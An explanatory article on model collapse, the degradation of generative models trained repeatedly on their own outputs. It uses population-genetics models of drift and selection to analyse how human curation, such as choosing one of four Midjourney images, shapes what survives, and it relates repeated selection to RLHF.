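# Can human selection stop models from degrading when they train on their own outputs?

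## What is the training loop, and where do human choices enter it?

Model collapse is the decline of generative AI models over repeated rounds of training on the outputs of earlier models. A generative model is a program that produces text, pictures or other content after training on many examples. People post many of these outputs on websites where developers collect training data, so new models train partly on the outputs of older ones. Rare content tends to disappear first. After enough rounds, a model can repeat itself or produce nonsense.

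However, outputs seldom reach a training set at random. Usually somebody has kept, posted or highly rated some and dropped others. Some researchers argue that this selection prevents models from degrading. Population geneticists, who study how gene variants become more or less common over generations, know a problem of the same form. Chance removes variants from any finite population and copying errors damage them, while selection favours some over others. Which variants survive depends on the relative strength of these forces.

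### What a generative model learns

A generative model learns a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible output. In the standard definition, given by Xie and Hu (2026) in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, the training examples come from an unknown distribution, p_data. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, until the model's distribution, p_θ, is close to p_data, and using the model means drawing samples from p_θ. A language model samples a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

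Suppose developers train an image model on pictures of butterflies, of which 90% are photographs, 9% watercolours and 1% woodcuts. If the model learns this distribution well, about one in a hundred of its pictures will be a woodcut. A style exists in the model only as the probability of producing it, so the model loses woodcuts when that probability falls to zero or near it.

### One generation of the loop

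The training loop alternates two steps, which *Context Collapse* (2026) labels "Fit" and "Sample". Developers fit a first model to human data and sample, say, 1,000 butterfly pictures from it. They fit a second model to those 1,000 pictures, sample 1,000 more from it, and so on. Each round is called a generation, and the process is called a self-consuming loop. The second model is not trained on the human pictures. If the first model's 1,000 pictures happen to include four woodcuts instead of the expected ten, the second model learns to produce woodcuts 0.4% of the time, and the third is fitted to samples drawn at about that rate.

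In practice developers mix their sources. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a paper in the journal *Nature*, write the distribution behind the next training set as

p_next = α · p_model + β · p_previous + γ · p_original,

where α, β and γ add up to 1. They are the shares of new model outputs, of the data behind the previous training set, and of original human data.

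Three data regimes recur in the research, and much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from studies assuming different ones. When developers *replace* their data, they discard the old training set each round and train only on the newest outputs, so α is 1. When they *accumulate*, they keep the human data and every later batch. If they start with 1,000 human pictures of butterflies and add 1,000 generated ones per round, they have 10,000 pictures after nine rounds, and the original 1,000 human pictures make up a tenth of them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared these two regimes and found that error on real data kept climbing under replacement but stayed far better controlled under accumulation.

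The third regime adds *fresh human data* in every generation, as when a developer crawls the web again each year and finds new human work among the generated material. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) distinguish this "fresh data loop" from loops that reuse a fixed human dataset. The distinction matters for rare content. If the first thousand human-made pictures of butterflies included no woodcuts, keeping those pictures will not add one, but a new batch of human pictures might.

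### What counts as collapse

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by one model pollute the training set of the next, so that later models represent reality inaccurately. In what they call early model collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution, its improbable content. In late model collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance.

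They trace the process to three sources of error, which compound over the generations:

- *Statistical approximation error* comes from finite samples. A thousand pictures may contain no example of something rare. Shumailov and colleagues treat this as the primary source, and it vanishes as the sample grows towards infinity.
- *Functional expressivity error* comes from a limited class of models. A single bell curve cannot fit data with two separate humps, however many data points there are. On its own this error does harm only in the first generation, because afterwards the data already have a shape that the model can represent.
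- *Functional approximation error* comes from imperfect training, for instance from biases in the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters or from a poor choice of training objective. It would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

The errors can push in different directions. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, ran several small neural networks through the loop against a known true distribution and measured how far they departed from what sampling chance alone would predict. Two networks that generate sequences smoothed the distribution by putting probability on items absent from their training data, which slowed the collapse but preserved spurious variants. An image network sharpened the distribution by concentrating on its most common outputs, and it collapsed faster than chance alone would predict.

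Other researchers use the word "collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 earlier papers. Three concern error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: variance shrinking towards zero, the loss or blurring of whole categories, the loss of rare content, or the appearance of content absent from the real data. The last concerns a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

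The definition of collapse can reverse a paper's conclusion. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of face generators on a mixture of real and generated faces. The distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, which they counted as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because they reserved the word for error that grows without bound. Schaeffer also co-wrote the second paper, so the position paper is not neutral, but anyone can check the two definitions against the graph.

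It is safer, then, to say whether quality, variety or fidelity gets worse. Quality is how good each output is on its own, such as whether a picture is sharp or a proof valid. Variety is how much the outputs differ from one another. A convenient measure of variety is the diversity H, the chance that two randomly drawn outputs are of different kinds, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of each kind's share. For the butterflies above, H is 1 − (0.9² + 0.09² + 0.01²), or about 0.18; if the three styles were equally common, it would be 0.67. Fidelity is how closely the model's distribution matches the original human one, including its proportions. A set with equal shares of the three styles has more variety than the original butterflies but would be an unfaithful copy of them.

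Alemohammad and colleagues measured quality, variety and fidelity separately. For quality they used precision, roughly the share of generated images that look like real ones. For variety they used recall, roughly the share of real images that the model could have produced. For fidelity they used a standard measure of distance between the sets of generated and real images. When each model trained only on unbiased samples from its predecessors, all three measures worsened. They then changed a setting so that the models favoured their most typical outputs. Precision rose, but recall fell faster than before and the distance from real data still grew. Handwritten digits stayed legible but became less varied, shrinking towards a single version of each digit.

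That experiment used the setting to represent both automatic quality controls and "cherry-picking" by hand, but no person selected any outputs. If human selection behaves like the setting, it could preserve quality while making the loss of variety worse. The claim that selection prevents collapse would then be true of quality but not of variety.

### Four pictures and one click

The image service Midjourney shows how a human choice enters the loop. A user types a description and gets a grid of four pictures. According to Midjourney's help page *Upscalers*, the user presses one of four buttons to separate a picture from the grid and can then enlarge it. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) downloaded pictures and descriptions from Midjourney's public channel on the chat platform Discord to build *JourneyDB*, a dataset of 4,692,751 images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably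 Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses this dataset as its main illustration. In its example, a user asks for a "butterfly going to the bathroom", gets four versions and enlarges one. Only enlarged pictures enter JourneyDB.

The click is a selection signal: a human choice that makes some outputs likelier than others to become training data. The rule "only enlarged pictures" is a filter, which decides what enters the next training set. Ferbach and colleagues model the click with a formula from the study of choice. Each picture has a reward r, a score for how much people like it, and the chance that the user picks picture k out of four is

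e^(r_k) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

If all four pictures have the same reward, each has a 25% chance of being chosen. If one has a reward of 1 and the others 0, it is chosen about 48% of the time and each of the others about 17%. Selection therefore favours the more popular pictures, but less popular ones still get through. Users can also choose only from what the model offers, so if none of the four butterflies is a woodcut, the user's choice cannot help preserve woodcuts.

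Sun and colleagues counted 1,730,639 distinct descriptions, or about 2.7 pictures for each, so people must often have reused a description or enlarged more than one picture from a grid. Besides choosing which pictures to enlarge, users decided what to ask for, and Sun and colleagues left out any picture that a user had made from another picture.

Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB mainly to test how well models understand generated images, but developers also train image generators on it. *Fine-T2I* (2026) lists it among the popular datasets for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) recommends it as training material for artistic styles, and *Diffusion-Sharpening* (2025) includes it among the datasets for a fine-tuning method. In these cases, other developers train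 their models on Midjourney's outputs. It is less clear whether Midjourney also trains its own models on the clicks. The AI researcher Jim Fan guessed that the company uses them as a reward signal on a massive scale, since they are easy to collect and match what users want.

### Other selection signals

When a user enlarges one of four pictures, the developer learns that the user preferred it to the other three, but not whether any of the four was good. A rating shows how good a person thought a picture was, and developers can also use ratings to select pictures that the raters never saw. Ferbach and colleagues describe how this was done for LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of a very large collection of web images. Developers took people's scores for generated pictures in another dataset and used them to train a reward model, which predicts the score a person would give. They then used the model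 to select about 120 million images, some of them AI-generated.

Publication is a cruder signal, since a person either posts a draft or does not, and nobody records why. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) treats publication as the first of several filters on public text. Ranking systems, which may respond to readers' votes, then determine what other people see, and moderators and data curators remove more text.

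Correctness checks need not depend on anyone's preferences. A filter that judges whether an output is correct or realistic is called a verifier. A computer program passes or fails its tests, and software can check each step of a formal proof. Riis contrasts these explicit tests with filters for open-ended prose, which may only strengthen patterns that editors and readers already favour.

### The counterparts in genetics

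The biological comparison is exact for the simplest models. Riis proved that when a model only reproduces word frequencies and fresh output replaces the whole text collection each round, the frequencies follow the standard genetic equations for drift, the random change that comes from finite samples. Gilestro uses the same equations and stresses that the "population" is the set of examples on which the next model trains, not the number of models or users. Ferbach and colleagues showed that if users choose among very many alternatives, each output's share is multiplied by e^r and divided by the average of e^r, where r is the output's reward. Biologists write the effect of fitness in the same form.

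Mutation is the least exact part of the analogy with biological evolution. Biological mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, while a given type of network tends to err in the same direction every generation.

| Population genetics | Model training | In the butterfly example |
|---|---|---|
| Gene variant (allele) | Kind of output | Woodcuts |
| Population size | Number of examples in the training sample | The 1,000 pictures behind the next model |
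| Heterozygosity | Diversity H | Chance that two random pictures differ in style |
| Drift | Random change in frequencies from finite sampling | Four woodcuts in a thousand instead of ten |
| Mutation | Learning error | Woodcuts that come out looking like pencil drawings |
| Fitness | e raised to the reward | How readily users enlarge a woodcut |
| Migration | Fresh human data | New pictures by human artists in each round |

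## What is lost when nobody selects the outputs?

If nobody selects the outputs, everything a model produces has the same chance of entering the next training set. Rare content still disappears, because random sampling misses some of it each time. Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright worked out the mathematics of this loss for gene variants in the early 1930s. Their model is the baseline for judging human selection, which can prevent degradation only if it outweighs these losses.

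### Refitting a model is random copying

The Wright–Fisher model describes a population with a fixed number of gene copies, n. Each copy in the next generation is a duplicate of one chosen at random from the current generation, and the same copy can be chosen more than once. By luck, some copies leave several descendants and others leave none. If a variant has frequency p, its number of copies in the next generation is distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Dividing that number by n gives the variant's new frequency, which replaces p when the process repeats.

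The simplest generative model records the share of each kind of output in its training data and then produces outputs in those proportions. Sampling n outputs from it and fitting the next model to them is the same procedure as tossing a coin n times and dividing the number of heads by n, which explains the exact match that Riis proved for word frequencies. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2010) made this connection well before today's generative models existed. It described a chain of learners, each of which estimates a coin's bias from its predecessor's tosses and then tosses a coin with that bias for its successor. In one run with 100 tosses per learner, after 115 generations a fair coin had become one that always landed tails.

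On average, a variant's frequency does not change. If woodcuts make up 1% of the butterfly pictures, the next thousand pictures will contain ten woodcuts on average, give or take about three. Unselected training therefore has no tendency to disfavour rare content. The damage comes from frequencies that happen to hit zero, because a model of this kind never produces something it has not seen. The chance that a kind of output with frequency p is missing from n outputs is

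(1 − p)^n.

A word with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 is missing from about 37% of 10,000-word batches, even though a batch of that size contains one copy on average.

Diversity H, the chance that two random outputs are of different kinds, also has a simple rule. Draw two outputs from the newly fitted model. With probability 1/n, both trace back to the same training example, so they are of the same kind. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the previous model, which differed with probability H. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by (1 − 1/n), and after t generations

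H_t = H_0 · (1 − 1/n)^t.

Gilestro checked this formula against simulations with 1,000 kinds of item and 200 samples per generation, and the two agreed to within 0.5%. At that sample size, expected diversity halves in about 139 generations. With 1,000 samples per generation, it takes about 693.

Eventually only one kind remains. As Shumailov and colleagues note, each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting frequency. The butterfly models have a 90% chance of ending with only photographs, a 9% chance of only watercolours and a 1% chance of only woodcuts.

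These formulas assume that developers replace all their data every round. Riis also covers partial replacement, where fresh output replaces a share α of the text. For a batch of the same size, the variance of the random change is then α² times what it is under full replacement, so replacing half the text cuts the variance to a quarter. A word missing from the new batch can also survive in the half that was kept.

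### Rare forms in a large corpus

Developers train language models on far more than 10,000 words. At that scale, drift stops mattering for common words, but it can still matter for rare forms, because its effect depends on how many copies of a form the corpus contains, not on the size of the corpus.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that a word with c occurrences in the original data survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−c/k). The time it takes to forget a word is thus roughly proportional to its initial count. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, approximated the random changes as a continuous process and estimated that the chance the word has vanished by generation k is about e^(−2c/k). The table applies the formulas to forms that start with different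 numbers of copies.

| Expected copies per batch at the start | Typical random change in one generation | Chance of being missing from the next batch | Chance of having vanished by generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37% | 98% |
| 10 | 32% | 0.005% | 82% |
| 100 | 10% | practically zero | 14% |
| 1,000 | 3% | practically zero | practically zero |

In a corpus of a trillion words, a word with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a hundred million copies, and its frequency typically changes by about 0.01% per generation. A phrase with only ten copies in that corpus is as likely to be lost as one with ten copies in a small corpus. Enlarging the corpus adds copies of every existing form, but it also adds new names, dialect words and obscure facts that occur only a few times and are therefore still at risk.

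Diversity H does not detect this kind of loss well because it depends mostly on the common forms. If woodcuts vanish from the butterfly pictures and the other two styles stay in the same proportion to each other, H falls only from 0.18 to 0.17.

Benati and colleagues also calculated how long it takes for a distribution to lose one of its kinds. The average time is proportional to the sample size, so doubling the training set doubles it. In simulations with 100 kinds and a million samples per generation, the first loss came after 45.6 generations on average, against a predicted 46.4. It came this early despite the large sample because the rarest kinds began with very few copies. The researchers also trained a small neural network to predict sequences that move among 30 states, and retrained it repeatedly on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples per round. Over 100 runs, the first state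 disappeared after 310.5 generations on average, and the spread of times closely matched the formula without any adjustment.

How worrying these numbers are depends on how long a generation lasts. If developers retrain on a new crawl of the web once a year, 100 generations take a century, and drift alone threatens only forms with a few copies. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow when samples are large and the fitting is close to optimal. But a team that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on a few thousand of its own outputs uses much smaller samples and can go through many generations in a week.

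Phrases often disappear before the individual words in them, since any particular sequence of words is rarer than its words. Riis illustrated this with a model that was fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and chose each word based on the two before it. When the model had no record of a two-word context, it backed off to one preceding word or none. Over ten generations of 120,000 tokens each, rare contexts vanished and the model backed off more often. It could still produce continuous prose, but the writing became more generic as it lost the phrases that had made it distinctive.

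Crutchfield and Whalen found an extreme case of the same effect. They started a chain of learners on random sequences of 0s and 1s in which two 0s never occur in a row. These chains lost their randomness much faster than the chains started on coin flips, and some ended in strict alternation, 010101. Half the symbols in such a sequence are 0s and half are 1s, so a count of single symbols would show the greatest possible diversity even though the sequence is entirely predictable.

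### The narrowing bell curve

Many quantities, such as the brightness of a picture, vary continuously, so there are no separate kinds to count. Researchers usually study this case with a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). In each generation, they draw n numbers from the curve and use the mean and variance of those numbers to define the next curve.

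The mean wanders at random, with no preferred direction. The variance shrinks to zero in the long run, even though each generation multiplies it by a random factor that averages exactly 1. This happens because gains and losses of equal percentage do not cancel. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. With large samples the factors stay close to 1, so each generation's effect is small, but it compounds. The variance of a typical run falls to about 37% of its starting value in n generations.

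Shumailov and colleagues proved that, with a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The mean hardly moves once the variance is close to zero, and Suresh and colleagues showed that it settles in every run, but at a different value each time. The expected distance still grows because in a few runs the variance happens to rise first, and the mean moves far from where it started.

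Shumailov and colleagues built a series of models, each made of two bell curves and fitted to a thousand samples from the model before it. By generation 50 the fitted shape no longer resembled the original, and by generation 2,000 it had shrunk almost to a point.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, settled how much each process matters: the wandering mean and the shrinking variance contribute equally to the loss of information. A short calculation shows why. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, is then

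½ · (m² + v − 1 − ln v)

for a later curve with mean m and variance v. After k generations, the average of m² is k/n. The average of v is still 1, and the average of −ln v is about k/n. The mean and the variance therefore each contribute about k/(2n). If the variance were known and did not have to be estimated, only the mean's share would remain, which is why estimating the variance doubles the rate of loss.

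The shrinking variance is harder to notice than the wandering mean, because it makes outputs look more and more typical, while the wandering mean eventually makes them look wrong. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* also proves that no estimation method can fundamentally beat this rate, so better fitting cannot stop a closed loop from degrading.

The total, k/n, grows in proportion to the number of generations. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) derives the same pattern for a broader class of statistical models with large samples. If developers discard old data, the expected divergence after G generations is G times the first model's. If they instead add each new batch to the old data, the expected divergence never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's, because each batch is a smaller share of the pool. The tenth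 batch is a tenth of the data, so it adds a hundredth of the variance that the first batch adds, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6.

### The language-model experiment in *Nature*

To see whether real language models degrade too, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured the model's performance by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on the Wikipedia text from 115 to 34.

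They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which made up a dataset the same size as the original. They trained nine generations of models on generated text this way and ran the whole experiment five times. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real text worsened by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data in every generation and trained for longer, it worsened only slightly.

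More and more of the generated text consisted of sequences that were very likely under the original model, as the theory of lost tails predicts. But a small and growing portion consisted of sequences that the original model would hardly ever have produced. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant remarks on revival architecture, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Repetition did not cause the decline. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original runs.

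The experiment shows that a language model can deteriorate quickly on its own output, but not how much of the damage came from drift due to finite sampling. The models did not sample their continuations at random but used beam search, which tracks the five most probable continuations so far and returns the best one. This favours likely text in every generation, whatever the sample size. Shumailov and colleagues also selected slightly in the other direction by carrying forward whichever model did best on held-out human text, and they point out that the collapse could have been worse without that step.

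### Networks that smooth and networks that sharpen

Gilestro's comparison of trained networks with pure drift separates chance from the networks' own biases. With one added setting, the Wright–Fisher model reproduces the smoothing that slowed the collapse of the sequence networks. That setting is a mutation rate, which moves a little probability from what the network has seen to everything it could produce. Smoothing keeps the probability of every kind of output above zero, so counting the surviving kinds makes a network look less degraded than it is. The network may still produce every kind, but in the wrong proportions.

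The image network sharpened instead. It was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Gilestro trained it on 30 kinds of handwritten digits (the ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), then trained each new copy only on digits the previous copy had drawn. After 15 generations, a separate classifier detected only one of the 30 kinds, and the drawings had merged into one blurred shape. Shumailov and colleagues saw something similar in their own digit autoencoder, whose outputs looked like a mixture of all the digits by generation 20.

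Even a small amount of sharpening compounds quickly, because common outputs become more common in every generation. In the original butterfly pictures, photographs outnumber woodcuts by 90 to 1. If each generation raises this ratio to the power of 1.1, it reaches about 141 to 1 after one generation and more than 100,000 to 1 after ten. A larger training set would not help, because this calculation doesn't involve chance.

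Shumailov and colleagues calculate that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples and the errors are purely random, its average distance from the original stays bounded only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the generation number. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example where every fit errs slightly in the same direction, and the sample size must then grow faster than the square of the generation number.

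Gilestro's results count against Benati and colleagues' suggestion that their formula can predict the start of collapse whatever model is used. The formula worked for a small network with only 30 states to learn and 100,000 examples to learn them from, conditions in which a network can copy proportions almost perfectly. When a network copies less accurately, its own bias can slow or speed up the losses, so the formula for drift is more useful as a reference point than as a forecast.

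### Why lost content does not return

Once woodcuts have a frequency of zero, no later sample contains them, and every model fitted to those samples gives them zero probability. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state, which the process can enter but cannot leave.

Gilestro compares the loss to Muller's ratchet, which the geneticist Hermann Muller described in 1964. In a population that reproduces without sex, offspring inherit all their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes add new ones. The ratchet turns when the individuals with the fewest mutations happen to die without offspring. The population cannot rebuild their genomes because it cannot combine the healthy parts of two damaged ones. Similarly, a model trained on the output of a single predecessor has no other source for what that predecessor lost.

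The comparison with Muller's ratchet is loose, though, because the ratchet requires new harmful mutations, whereas a training loop loses woodcuts even if every copy is perfect. Gilestro's simulation reproduces the irreversibility but does not model the mutations. The loss of a neutral variant through genetic drift is a closer match.

In a table of frequencies, a phrase that falls to zero can never return, but a real language model gives every token some positive probability, so it could in principle produce a lost phrase again. In practice, a phrase with a probability of one in a thousand trillion will almost certainly not appear in a trillion words of output, and the next model will have no examples of it.

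Developers, unlike Muller's asexual population, can also return to an old dataset or an earlier model, or collect new human work. The loss is permanent only if models keep training solely on their own outputs. A developer who has kept the original woodcuts can put them back into the training set.

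## What does repeated human selection do to a model's outputs?

Without selection, a kind of output becomes more or less common only through chance or a model's own errors. Selection adds a consistent trend, because the outputs people prefer make up a larger share of each new training set. Population geneticists isolate the effect of selection by assuming a population so large that chance averages out and copying so accurate that offspring match their parents. The calculations below make the same two assumptions about models.

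### The selection equation

Suppose a model produces N pictures, and a share p_i of them are of kind i. The fitness of that kind, w_i, is the average number of copies that each of its pictures contributes to the next training set. Kind i then contributes N · p_i · w_i pictures. The whole training set contains N · w̄ pictures, where w̄ is the mean fitness, or the sum of p_i · w_i over all kinds. Dividing the first number by the second gives the kind's new share:

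p_i(next) = p_i · w_i / w̄.

A kind of output gains share if its fitness is above the mean and loses share if it is below. Its share can therefore fall even if people like it as much as before, because the spread of better-liked kinds raises the mean.

For example, a model's butterfly pictures might be 60% photographs, 30% watercolours and 10% woodcuts, with a fitness of 2 for woodcuts and 1 for the other two styles.

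| Round | Photographs | Watercolours | Woodcuts | Mean fitness | Diversity H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 55% | 27% | 18% | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 46% | 23% | 31% | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 15% | 7% | 78% | 1.78 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 99.1% | 1.99 | 0.02 |

Ratios make the pattern easier to follow, because w̄ cancels out of them. Each round doubles the ratio of woodcuts to photographs, from 1:6 at the start to 32:6 after five rounds and 1,024:6 after ten. Photographs and watercolours have equal fitness, so their ratio stays at 2:1 even when together they make up less than 1% of the pictures.

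When users prefer a rare style, repeated selection first increases diversity by making that style about as common as the others, then reduces diversity as the style becomes more common than the rest. An experiment that stopped after two rounds would show only the increase, even though almost no diversity would remain after ten. If users had preferred photographs instead, diversity would have fallen from the first round.

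### Choosing one picture out of K

Users of an image service pick one picture out of a few rather than assigning fitness values. Ferbach and colleagues derived the effect of such choices by assuming that a picture's chance of being picked is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward.

When each user chooses among K random outputs, the share of any output x changes from p(x) to p(x) · H(x), where the factor H(x) is the average value of

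K · e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + the sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals),

taken over all the rivals that x might face. The fraction is the chance that x wins, and the K in front reflects that x could occupy any of the K places in the grid. (This factor H(x) has nothing to do with the diversity H.) Outputs with a factor above 1 become more common.

As K grows, the picture's own term becomes a negligible part of the denominator, and the sum over its rivals approaches K times the average of e^r. The K's cancel, leaving

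H(x) → e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r).

This is the selection equation with e^r as fitness. A fitness of 2 corresponds to a reward of about 0.69.

Selection is weaker when K is smaller. The factor H(x) never exceeds K, because the fraction inside the average is always below 1. For example, a style that makes up 1% of a model's pictures can appear in at most 4% of its grids of four, and users can choose it only where it appears. With grids of four, a style that starts at one in a thousand therefore needs at least five rounds to reach half of all pictures, however strongly users prefer it.

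Small grids also give users fewer chances to pick a woodcut. When woodcuts make up 10% of the pictures, about 66% of grids of four and 81% of pairs contain none, so the user's choice can't favor them. For the example above, the exact formula gives the following shares for woodcuts, starting from 10%.

| Pictures per choice | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 34% | 73% |
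| 4 | 15% | 57% | 95% |
| Very many | 18% | 78% | 99% |

Ten rounds of choosing from four pictures move woodcuts about as far as 7.5 rounds of the ideal equation, and ten rounds of choosing between two move them about as far as 4.6 rounds. Choosing from a larger grid of pictures speeds up the shift without changing its direction.

Later papers put general limits on this slowdown. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, calculated how quickly a less-liked output must become rarer relative to a better-liked one. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and two outputs' rewards differ by 1, the ratio of the worse output's probability to the better one's falls each round to at most 92% of its previous value when K is 2, 82% when K is 4, and 37% when K is unlimited. These are worst cases, and selection usually works faster. Falahati,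 Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, proved that for outputs near the top of the reward scale, the gap between the exact factor and its large-K limit shrinks at least as fast as √(log K / K). This rate is slow, since going from 4 pictures to 100 reduces the bound by a little under two thirds.

### Variance drives the improvement

How much does the average output improve in one round? Under the selection equation, the new mean fitness is the sum of p_i · w_i² divided by w̄. Subtracting the old mean gives

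gain in mean fitness = (average of w² − w̄²) / w̄ = Var(w) / w̄.

In the first round of the example, the variance in fitness is 0.09 and the mean is 1.1, so the mean rises by 0.082, to 1.18. If every picture had the same fitness, the variance would be zero and selection would not raise the mean.

For users who choose among K pictures, Ferbach and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, their Lemma 2.2:

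average e^r (next) ≥ average e^r (now) + ((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward among the first model's outputs. With four pictures per choice, the bound guarantees that the mean in the example rises by at least 0.034 in the first round. The actual rise is 0.052.

The lemma also implies that the variance shrinks to zero. The average of e^r cannot exceed e^(r*), so the gains over all rounds add up to a finite total. Each gain is at least a fixed multiple of that round's variance, so the variances also add up to a finite total, which is possible only if they approach zero. Selection therefore removes the reward differences it relies on, and in the limit all outputs have the same reward.

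Fisher published the biological counterpart in 1930 as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection". Under this theorem, the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. When generations don't overlap, the rate equals the variance divided by the mean fitness, as in the formula above. *Maternal-Offspring Interactions* derives that version for a population in an unchanging environment.

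The average fitness of a population does not always rise, though many biologists took Fisher to mean that it does. His statement, as *On Mathematical Theory of Selection* quotes it, makes exceptions for "mutation, migration, change of environment and the effect of random sampling". In the training loop, mutation corresponds to learning errors, migration to fresh human data, change of environment to changing tastes, and the effect of random sampling to drift.

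Changing tastes are the easiest exception to overlook. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) splits the change in mean fitness into two parts. The part due to changes in how common each type is equals the variance in fitness. The part due to changes in the types' own fitness is zero only in special cases, such as when every type's fitness is constant. *The purpose of adaptation* gives an example in which selfish individuals always do better than their neighbours, so selection favours selfishness. But as selfishness spreads, everyone ends up worse off and average fitness falls.

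Something similar can happen with pictures. Suppose users like woodcuts for their novelty, so that a woodcut's fitness is 2 minus the share of woodcuts, while every other picture has a fitness of 1. Woodcuts always have the higher fitness, so they keep spreading. Mean fitness rises to 1.25 when they make up half of the pictures, then falls back towards 1 as they take over. Users would end up no happier than if there had been no woodcuts. Lemma 2.2 excludes this case by assuming that rewards stay fixed.

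### Where the loop ends

If rewards do stay fixed, Ferbach and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 shows that the models converge to the first model's distribution with every output below the top reward r* removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. The theorem requires that the first model produce top-reward outputs with positive probability. Otherwise the models keep narrowing towards the maximum reward without settling.

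This supports part of the claim that selection prevents collapse. If people consistently reward sharp pictures or valid proofs, sharpness or validity improves from one generation to the next, even when all the training data come from models. But selection protects only the qualities people reward. If users choose pictures of butterflies for their colours and ignore the number of legs, selection does nothing to keep that number right.

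The theorem also implies that the loop can do no better than the best outputs the first model could already produce, because selection cannot raise the probability of a kind of output from zero. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives the evolutionary version of this limit. Without mutation, mean fitness rises until it reaches the highest fitness in the original population. Mutation can introduce new types, but a steady rise is then no longer guaranteed.

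The ceiling is less strict for real language models, because they assign hardly any text a probability of exactly zero. An output with a probability of one in a million and twice the fitness of everything else would make up about half of all outputs after 20 rounds, if the early batches were large enough to contain it. Learning errors can also produce outputs that no earlier model was likely to make, and a few of these may be improvements.

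How much variety remains at the end depends on how many kinds of output tie for the highest fitness. If watercolours and woodcuts both had a fitness of 2 in the example, both would survive, at 75% and 25%, because selection preserves the ratio between equally rewarded kinds. A verifier that only passes or fails each proof rewards all valid proofs equally, so in theory they all survive in their original proportions. Fine-grained ratings create few ties, and small differences compound. A kind with a 1% advantage in fitness doubles its ratio to its rivals in about 70 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues assume that everybody shares a single reward, but Falahati and colleagues found that several favourites can survive when curators disagree.

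### The link to preference training

Developers often train models on human preferences directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and an algorithm then adjusts the generative model to increase its reward. To keep the model from drifting too far, the algorithm maximises

average reward − β · (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model),

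where the penalty weight β sets the price of moving away. The best possible solution has a known form: each output's starting probability, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the total is 1.

Repeated selection gives nearly the same expression. One round multiplies each probability by e^r, so t rounds multiply it by e^(t·r), which matches the RLHF formula when β = 1/t. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of retraining on selected outputs, with many candidates per choice, therefore have the same result as RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. Five rounds correspond to a weight of 0.2, and ten rounds to 0.1.

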